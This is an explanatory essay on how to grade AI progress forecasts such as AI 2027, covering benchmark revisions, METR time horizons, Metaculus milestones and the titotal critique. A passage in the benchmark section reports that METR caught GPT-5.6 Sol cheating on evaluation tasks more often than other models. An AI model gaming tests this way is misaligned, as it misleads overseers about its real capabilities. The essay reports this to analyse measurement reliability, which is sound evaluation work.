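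The estimated starting point for the research speed-up changed after the scenario came out. METR published a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer over tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for its start. In a comment under the post, the AI Futures Project conceded that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. In a hypothetical example, if they had forecast a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and later decided that the true rise was from 1.0 to 1.2, the increase would be as large as they predicted but would only reach their original starting figure.

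Even after the grader settles every multiplier, the average depends on how they are grouped. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as forecast. Averaging over all 15 gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead summarized each category before combining them, which gave 58–66%. A simplified example shows why this is lower. If seven computing predictions have multipliers of 1.0, and two predictions in each of four other categories have multipliers of 0.5, the average of the 15 predictions is 0.73 but the average of the five categories is 0.6.

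They prefer the lower figure because they consider computing power less important than the other categories. They are mostly uncertain about what a given amount of it can achieve, and they can track AI's abilities directly. This reason is sensible, and the lower figure made their scenario look less accurate, so they were probably not trying to flatter themselves. But they had moved their own forecasts later during 2025, and a low figure suited those newer forecasts. Only weights fixed in April 2025 could rule out both motives. The choice makes a big difference to anyone who projects the pace forward. The 32 months from publication to the story's superintelligence would become 49 months at 65%, but only 38 at 84%.

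Averaging multipliers can also mislead. If one measure runs at twice the forecast speed and another at half, the mean is 1.25, so progress appears to be 25% faster than forecast. But the first took half as long as expected and the second took twice as long, so on average they took 25% longer. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, which is the forecast speed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo updated the headline figure to about 75% in July 2026. This figure is easy to confuse with February's mean over single predictions, also 75%, which they had considered a worse indicator.

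For claims without numbers, they gave each passage a short verdict, such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate", and concluded that most of these claims were on pace. Some passages were specific enough to be proved wrong. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they judged the real lead to be two months at most. Other passages were easy to get right. The description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out, as they admit.

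Verdicts like these are little help in estimating the pace of progress, and a number such as the time horizon is a better guide. The story describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which could be true at 50% of the predicted pace or at 90%. One reader commented that the team's April graph seemed to give Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. By that standard nobody had built Agent-1 yet, although the AI Futures Project had graded most of the passages about it as accurate. The real systems may have resembled Agent-1 in character but been much less capable.

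### Three conditions out of four

Some milestones have several conditions, all of which must hold. One well-known example is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

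- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to it and try to tell it from a human, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which requires it to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams
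- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. This does not make the milestone 75% complete, because the question asks for one system and Mollick's list names three. Even if one model could do all three, the milestone would not be reached until a system also met the last condition.

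Suppose forecasters gave each of the first three conditions a 95% chance of being met by some deadline, and the Atari game a 20% chance. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.95³ × 0.2, or 17%. Once a system has met the first three, that chance rises by only three percentage points, to 20%, even though three quarters of the conditions have been met.

The last condition to be met is not always obvious in advance. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* described the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an adversary, a judge trying to catch the system out.

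While AI models improved, the forecasters' date for this milestone moved later. On 31 August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By 20 June 2026, less than ten months on, it had slipped 14 months to 23 June 2028.

This does not mean that the forecasters had become more pessimistic. In August 2025 they had given a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026, and when those dates passed without an announcement, that probability had to move to later dates. If they had deleted every date before 20 June 2026 and kept the rest of their forecast, the median would have moved to about May 2029, assuming an even spread of probability between the published quartiles. Their actual median was almost a year earlier, so it seems that good news about AI had partly offset the passing of time.

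The date has since moved forward again, to 3 September 2027 in the Metaculus figures for 26 October 2026. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, about a month before those figures. A past date can still be correct, because the question resolves to the day when a qualifying system and its capabilities were first described in public, even if the judges rule later. Some forecasters may also have forgotten to update.

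### When the wording and the purpose disagree

The Metaculus question was meant to find out when AI would become general. whybyfire's blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared. But these were two separate systems, and the question was meant to be about one system that could do everything. If today's models cannot learn an unfamiliar game in 100 hours, that is evidence that they are less general than they seem, but if nobody has properly tried, the Atari condition keeps the question open only on a technicality.

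Events can also satisfy a milestone's wording but not its purpose. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's ability to help with bioweapons was on track because OpenAI had raised its biological risk level to "High" and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a level in its own safety policy. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project post that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing ASL-3. A company can raise its risk level as a precaution before anyone has demonstrated the ability.

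The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) has more cases of both kinds. In mid-January 2026 its author chose five kinds of task and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier example of each by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. The author scored all ten predictions on 13 August in a post called "Hurtling through 2026", with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Kind of task | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
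|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: not yet | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a very good text game or visual novel: not done |
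| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs that software had checked. Several people told the author that the systems could not explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves, but the author counted the prediction as beaten in spirit because in January the author had been thinking mainly about the mathematics. The visual novel prediction is also doubtful. Developers sell games advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the prediction allowed only a one-paragraph prompt, and the author suspects that most of these games needed more human help.

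The author's overall impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but a rough count varies with how the two doubtful cases are treated. The ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year. By 13 August, 60% of the time had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. Counting both doubtful cases gives four successes, a third more than expected. Counting only the visual novel gives three, which is on pace, and counting neither gives two, a third fewer than expected. The author also warns that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so progress on messier work may be slower.

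### Strict and generous graders

In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the verdicts on the 2019 predictions: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. All-or-nothing grading, which counts only the "true" verdicts, gives Kurzweil 12%. Counting "weakly true" as true gives him 24%, and a sliding scale that scores the five verdicts at 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% gives him about 30%. He does badly under every method because more than half of his predictions were plainly wrong. For example, he expected phone calls in 2019 to routinely include three-dimensional images so realistic that the other person would seem physically present.

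Kurzweil claimed success for predictions that others graded as failures. Commenters on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covers the 2009 predictions, discussed why this might happen. A vague prediction may seem true to a charitable reader and false to a strict one. One commenter added that "X is Y" could mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or was Y at least once.

According to the same comment, Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. This can change a grade a lot. Suppose a forecaster writes paragraphs of five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. A grader who marks each claim separately gives a score of about 80%. A grader who requires the whole paragraph to be right passes about a third of the paragraphs, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

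In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the blogger Dan Luu is stricter than Armstrong's volunteers. Luu assessed futurists from a Wikipedia list and gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%. According to *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, Luu also criticized a kinder assessment by Holden Karnofsky, who had rated Kurzweil "fine" to "mediocre" based on two earlier analyses. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summarizes Luu's view of futurists' track record as "overall quite bad".

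However, strict grading can only mark a prediction wrong if it is precise enough to score. Luu found the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, so Naisbitt has no percentage, even though Luu thought he was probably better on the big picture than almost everyone else on the list. Kaku's 3% is not comparable with the 57% in the State of AI Report, because the graders used different rules on different kinds of predictions.

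### Rules to fix in advance

A grader can settle most of these disputes before any results come in:

- Publish the starting value, the scale and the whole predicted path, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the result.
- Match the method to the claim. A pace multiplier suits a quantity that grows steadily, such as revenue. All or nothing suits a milestone that has no effect until a system meets the last condition.
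- Give each condition its own forecast if a milestone has several, and say which one will probably come last.
- Decide how to divide the text into predictions, how to group them and how much each group counts.
- Keep the original figures. If someone later corrects a starting value or finds an error in a graph, publish the grade both ways.
- Write down the purpose of each milestone in a sentence, and name an outsider who will decide whether events have met it. Where the wording and the purpose disagree, record both verdicts.
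- Say what will replace a test if its makers change or withdraw it.

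## What if the test a forecast relies on changes or runs out?

A grader who fixes every rule in advance may still be unable to grade a forecast, because the test may not stay usable until the end date. Its makers may repair it and change the scores, or AI models may become too capable for it to measure. Researchers may also correct the forecast's starting figure. All three have happened to *AI 2027* in less than two years.

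### A repaired test with different scores

"AI 2027" predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025. But OSWorld used live websites, and many of its tasks had broken since its release in April 2024. Some sites had changed their layout or started to block automated visitors, and some booking dates had passed. Other tasks had been faulty from the start because the grading software accepted only one of several correct answers.

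XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 problems. They mostly changed the grading software and left the tasks alone so that old and new scores would stay comparable. They released the repaired version on 28 July 2025, in the middle of the period the forecast covered.

The scores changed anyway. The blog post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% on the old version to 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. An agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on the new version on 3 October, so the blogger concluded that the forecast had come true about a month late. A commenter guessed that the best score on the original version was still only about 56%.

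The blogger treats the two versions as interchangeable, partly because skilled humans are reported to score around 70% on both. But XLANG Lab took the human figure for the new version from its original study, so the matching scores can't show that the two are equally hard.

METR has also revised its time horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a task was confusing or had a scoring error. The new estimates for old models differed a good deal from the previous ones:

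| Model | Old estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Progress now looked faster because the older models' scores had fallen and the newer models' scores had risen. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. A forecast of a doubling every 165 days would have seemed right in December and too cautious in February, although no model had changed.

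The next revision, in March, corrected a statistical mistake. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled human and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the estimated chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's calculation also included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. To see why this matters, suppose a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and there are few longer tasks to test it on. Its time horizon is 8 hours if β is 1, but 16 hours if β is 2/3. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

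### When models outgrow the test

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

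OpenAI had noticed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers then examined 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 83.6%, just under the forecast of 85%. The faults don't fully explain why the forecast was too high, because the actual score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, nine points below even that limit.

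Models could get past the limit by remembering answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one it recalled the release notes of the software it was supposed to fix. When OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced the official solution or the exact wording of some problems. The faulty tests lower scores and the remembered answers raise them, so a grader can't tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

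METR's tasks have become too short. Since May 2026, METR has warned in a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. None of those tasks takes a human more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest.

Near this ceiling, a few results can change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in March, but only 7 hours 11 minutes if METR left out the publicly available tasks. Even counting all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because it made the fitted curve steeper.

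The ceiling was a bigger problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts, as R&D World reported:

- Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
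- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, yet the choice among them would determine how *AI 2027* is graded. The typical curve from its April 2025 model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Every task in Time Horizon 1.1 is less than a third of that length, so no result on it could reliably show that the forecast had come true.

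METR published a harder set of evaluations on 20 November. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A grader who applies an old forecast to the new tasks would therefore have to decide how much work requiring judgement should count, a question the forecaster may never have considered.

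### A corrected starting point

*AI 2027* also predicted that AI would make algorithmic research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. No benchmark measures this uplift, so graders have to estimate it. The forecasters later lowered their estimate of its starting level, which made progress in 2025 look slow compared with the forecast, even though uplift may have risen as fast as they predicted.

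The effect on the grade fades with time. In their example, uplift started at 1.0 instead of 1.2. Suppose it then rises by the predicted 0.2 every year.

| Years after the forecast | Predicted uplift | Actual uplift | Delay | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 year | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 year | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1 year | 0.75 |

The pace multiplier is zero after one year and then rises slowly towards 1, while the delay stays at one year. If the forecast is wrong about speed, the delay changes instead, so grading the same forecast twice can help distinguish the two errors.

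A wrong starting point can still affect later dates. If uplift was lower than estimated, research was slower than estimated too, and a delay that starts at one year may grow.

The evidence about the starting point is weak. In METR's randomized trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later company survey, however, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in their coding. The AI Futures Project notes that even this would speed up AI research as a whole by much less than twofold, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

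METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has two ten-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for one and make no difference to the other. AI would save five hours out of 20, but if the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably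 made developers more reluctant. In addition, developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but the trial can't show by how much. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more developers to accept the rules. METR is also considering giving every developer the same tasks so that they can't hold back the ones that suit AI, though these tasks may be less like their usual work.

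### Rescoring old models

The most direct remedy for a changed test is to run the old models on the new version. METR did this for Time Horizon 1.1, but it rescored only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed substantial changes to the software that runs them. Each evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Rescoring the models also doesn't settle how to grade the forecast. If a forecaster predicted a time horizon of four hours on the old tasks, the grader can't simply look for four hours on the new ones, because the prediction is still on the old scale.

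### Linking the two scales

A grader can convert a forecast's target to a new version of a test by comparing models that have taken both versions. This is unreliable with only two models, as with OSWorld. Operator scored seven points lower on the new version, which would turn the 65% target into 58%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored eight points higher, which would make it 73%. The best system scored 61% when the new version came out, so it either met the target on time or fell 12 points short. Drawing a straight line through both models gives an absurd target of 17.5%, because the model that did better on the old version did worse on the new one.

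With more models, researchers can use item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied it to 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A conversion that works for weak models may therefore fail for strong ones.

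METR linked its old and new scales by keeping the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not rescored, and using new estimates for later models. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days. This is reassuring only if the three old estimates would hold on the new tasks. They may not, because the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 that METR rescored fell by at least a third.

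Linking tests is easier if the forecast is about a rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. However, the reanalysis used the same tasks. When METR replaced the tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

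### Naming a fallback test in advance

A forecaster can name a second test, but must also predict a score on it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but *AI 2027* included no forecast for SWE-bench Pro because that test did not exist yet.

A test isn't a suitable fallback just because it has a similar name. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with 108 tasks that take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours. The research organization Epoch AI describes it as a separate, harder benchmark, so a score of 65% on it would mean something quite different from 65% on the original OSWorld.

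If a forecaster doesn't name a replacement test, critics and defenders can each choose one that suits them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, which show much shorter time horizons than METR's tasks. Such data may better reflect how useful AI is, but they would test a claim the forecaster didn't make. A forecaster who can't foresee which tests will exist can at least say what the replacement should measure and who should choose it.

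### Declaring an item ungradable

If nothing else works, the grader can leave the item out. This avoids a false verdict, but tests tend to run out when progress is fast, so leaving items out can skew the record, just as calling off bets when companies slow down can.

The grader can often still use part of the result. If METR can say only that a model's time horizon is above 16 hours, a forecast of at least 8 hours is still correct, and only forecasts above 16 hours have to be left unresolved.

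## How much does progress so far say about the end date?

A milestone reached on time supports a forecast's end date only to the extent that rival forecasts gave that milestone a lower chance. Even a good early record is compatible with a wide range of end dates.

### When a hit is evidence

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a milestone's on-time arrival should change the probability of fast AI progress. Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, so the odds are 3 to 7. If the milestone had a 60% chance of arriving on time under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. When the milestone arrives on time, the reader multiplies the odds by 2 to get 6 to 7, so the chance of fast progress rises to 6/13, or 46%.

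If the milestone had a 90% chance under fast progress and an 80% chance under slow progress, the ratio of the two would be only 1.125, and reaching the milestone would raise the chance of fast progress to about 33%.

| Chance of arriving on time: fast progress | Slow progress | Belief in fast progress after a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |

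Reaching a milestone that nearly everyone expects is only weak evidence for the fast forecast, but missing it is stronger evidence against that forecast. A forecaster can therefore get many easy predictions right without becoming much more credible. A claim that was already true when the forecast was published has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence either way.

Applying the rule to *AI 2027* requires knowing what other people expected. The AI Futures Project mentions a survey of forecasters' AI predictions for 2025. The forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while the scenario's figure for OpenAI was only slightly too low. This is evidence for the scenario over those forecasters. The scenario's miss on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence, because the forecasters also predicted too high a score. They expected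 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%.

Several hits count as separate evidence only if each would still have been surprising given the others. Two independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the 30% to 63%. If the second milestone almost always follows the first, the estimate should stay close to the 46% that the first alone supports.

METR's November 2026 report implied a speed-up at Anthropic that was unlikely under every available forecast. Comparing the forecasts would still show which did least badly. But when all of them do badly, the explanation may be one that nobody had considered, so Lifland and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the forecasting model itself.

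### Turning a pace into a date

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and about the end of June 2029. The AI Futures Project also gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. It does not state the date it counted from, but counting from publication reproduces its figures.

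At the team's updated pace of 75%, the takeoff would instead begin in August 2027 and end in December 2028.

The calculation assumes that one multiplier holds throughout. The grades covered only the first nine months, when AI did little to speed up AI research, whereas the story's final year depends on AI speeding up research enormously. Here are the dates if the pace was 65% until the end of 2025 and then changed:

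| Pace from January 2026 | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the scenario's speed | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 50% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

All three rows fit the 2025 results equally well, because they differ only in what happens afterwards.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the middle row was too early. They expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in later years, which is plausible because a company cannot keep multiplying its budget at the same rate. To estimate the effect, they adjusted their newer model to produce the middle row's dates with steady growth, then added the slowdown. This gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030, about the same as a drop to 50% of the scenario's speed. The model left out AI's help in designing better chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

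Neither author adopted these dates as a personal forecast. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

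When a reader asked how much a year of results should reduce the uncertainty about this milestone, the AI Futures Project replied that the uncertainty should fall on average but could rise if progress turned out slow. The remaining possibilities would then stretch over more years, and in those later years computing power and staff would be growing more slowly, so each further step would take longer.

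### Curves that agree now and part later

A grader who extends a trend has to choose the shape of the curve as well as its speed. The AI 2027 timelines model started from a 15-minute time horizon at an 80% success rate and a typical doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version the doubling time stayed constant, which is exponential growth. In another, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

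*T* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months.

With *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

| Time horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 months | 8.6 months |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 256 hours, about six working weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
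| 2,048 hours, about a working year | 13 | 58.5 months | 33.6 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

These figures leave out the model's assumed speed-up from AI helping with research. They are also based on steady progress over time, whereas the doublings in the model depended on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

After nine months, the first curve gives a time horizon of 60 minutes and the second gives 65. No test of AI models can reliably detect that difference, and METR's correction of March 2026 changed some estimates by more than that. Yet the two curves reach a time horizon of one working year at dates more than two years apart.

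After 18 months the gap is easier to see, with the exponential curve at 4 hours and the accelerating curve at 7.2. But a reader who measures 7.2 hours can still fit an exponential curve by shortening the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3.7. This faster exponential curve reaches a working year after 48 months, 15 months later than the accelerating curve. Both curves give the measurement almost the same probability, so the reader's choice between them depends mostly on what they believed beforehand.

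People who study METR's real data have the same difficulty. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January 2026 revision, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The blogger expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, accounts for a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Growing from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 2.2 years at the faster rate and 4.7 at the slower one.

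The end date remained uncertain even after the sharp acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues extended the new trends in several ways, and their central dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several errors but defended the approach.

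The main disagreement was about the accelerating curve, to which the model had given 45% of the probability. titotal thought there was little reason to choose a curve that was bound to reach infinity within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that its reasoning had been underdeveloped, but now thought that 45% had been too low. It offered two arguments:

- An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its time horizon. If anyone ever builds one, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.
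- Long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can handle a 1,000-year task needs fewer new skills to reach 2,000 years than an AI going from one minute to two.

Both arguments are reasonable grounds for expecting the curve to bend at some point, but not necessarily in 2025. Lifland expected growth to speed up substantially once tasks took weeks or months. He tried to estimate the rate by comparing how hard different jumps in task length would be. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling should take 7% less time than the one before, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. Nobody has measured this percentage, and lowering it from 10% to 7% delays the infinite time horizon by 19 months, from 45 months to 64, if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

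titotal also found that the model depended surprisingly little on what AI could currently do. If the starting time horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months, because the formula for that date contains only the doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks.

The AI Futures Project replied that a user who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the current doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should be on an earlier, slower part of the same curve. Halving the starting time horizon to 7.5 minutes would make the next doubling take 5 months, so the horizon would reach infinity 5 months later than before. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay it by about 160 years. This is a good way to use the curve, but the published model took the two numbers as separate inputs. A disappointing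 test result would have barely changed its forecast date unless the forecasters also changed the doubling time by hand.

When titotal ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past, it fitted old time horizons badly. It also implied that a few years earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI. The AI Futures Project traced this to a coding error in how the research speed-up grew from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Halfway there, the program used the geometric mean of the two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87.

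Correcting the error made the accelerating curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest points worse. The team admitted that this was partly luck, since it had not run the model backwards before publishing. It also warned against relying too much on such checks, because the historical record has few points and combines three sets of tasks.

Another complaint was about a graph that team members had used to show new AI models keeping up with the forecast, because its curve had not come from the timelines model. The AI Futures Project agreed that it should have used a real simulation or labelled the graph more clearly. But it pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulation, so the new models would have looked even more impressive next to the real forecast. This is correct as far as speed goes, but the team also accepted that the results were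 mostly evidence of how fast time horizons were doubling, not of whether the doublings were getting shorter, which was what it needed to show.

The team's second model was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to AI scores on these tasks, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The AI Futures Project said it had given those dates and some reasons for them, and has since made the adjustment clearer. titotal objected more generally that the models had too many parameters for so few data points. The team answered that it would otherwise have had to account for the same factors by intuition, which readers could not inspect. That is a fair defence of publishing the models, but the dates the forecasters chose are still opinions, even when a simulation uses them.

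Corrections to the AI Futures Project's simpler model moved its median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's parameters, and cut the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The error in the research speed-up accounted for nine months of the delay. The project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each, and considers revisions like this normal in a young field.

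That is a change of 27 months with hardly any new information about AI. For comparison, progress at 65% of the expected pace in 2025 delayed the start of the takeoff by only 11 months. Anyone who treated the model's output as a measurement would have made an error larger than the correction from the first year of real progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the replacement model put full coding automation another three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

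### Working backwards from the end date

One can work backwards from the predicted end date, instead of extending a trend forwards, by asking what must be true at each earlier point. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, did this in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic had written in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but it had published almost no predictions for the time in between.

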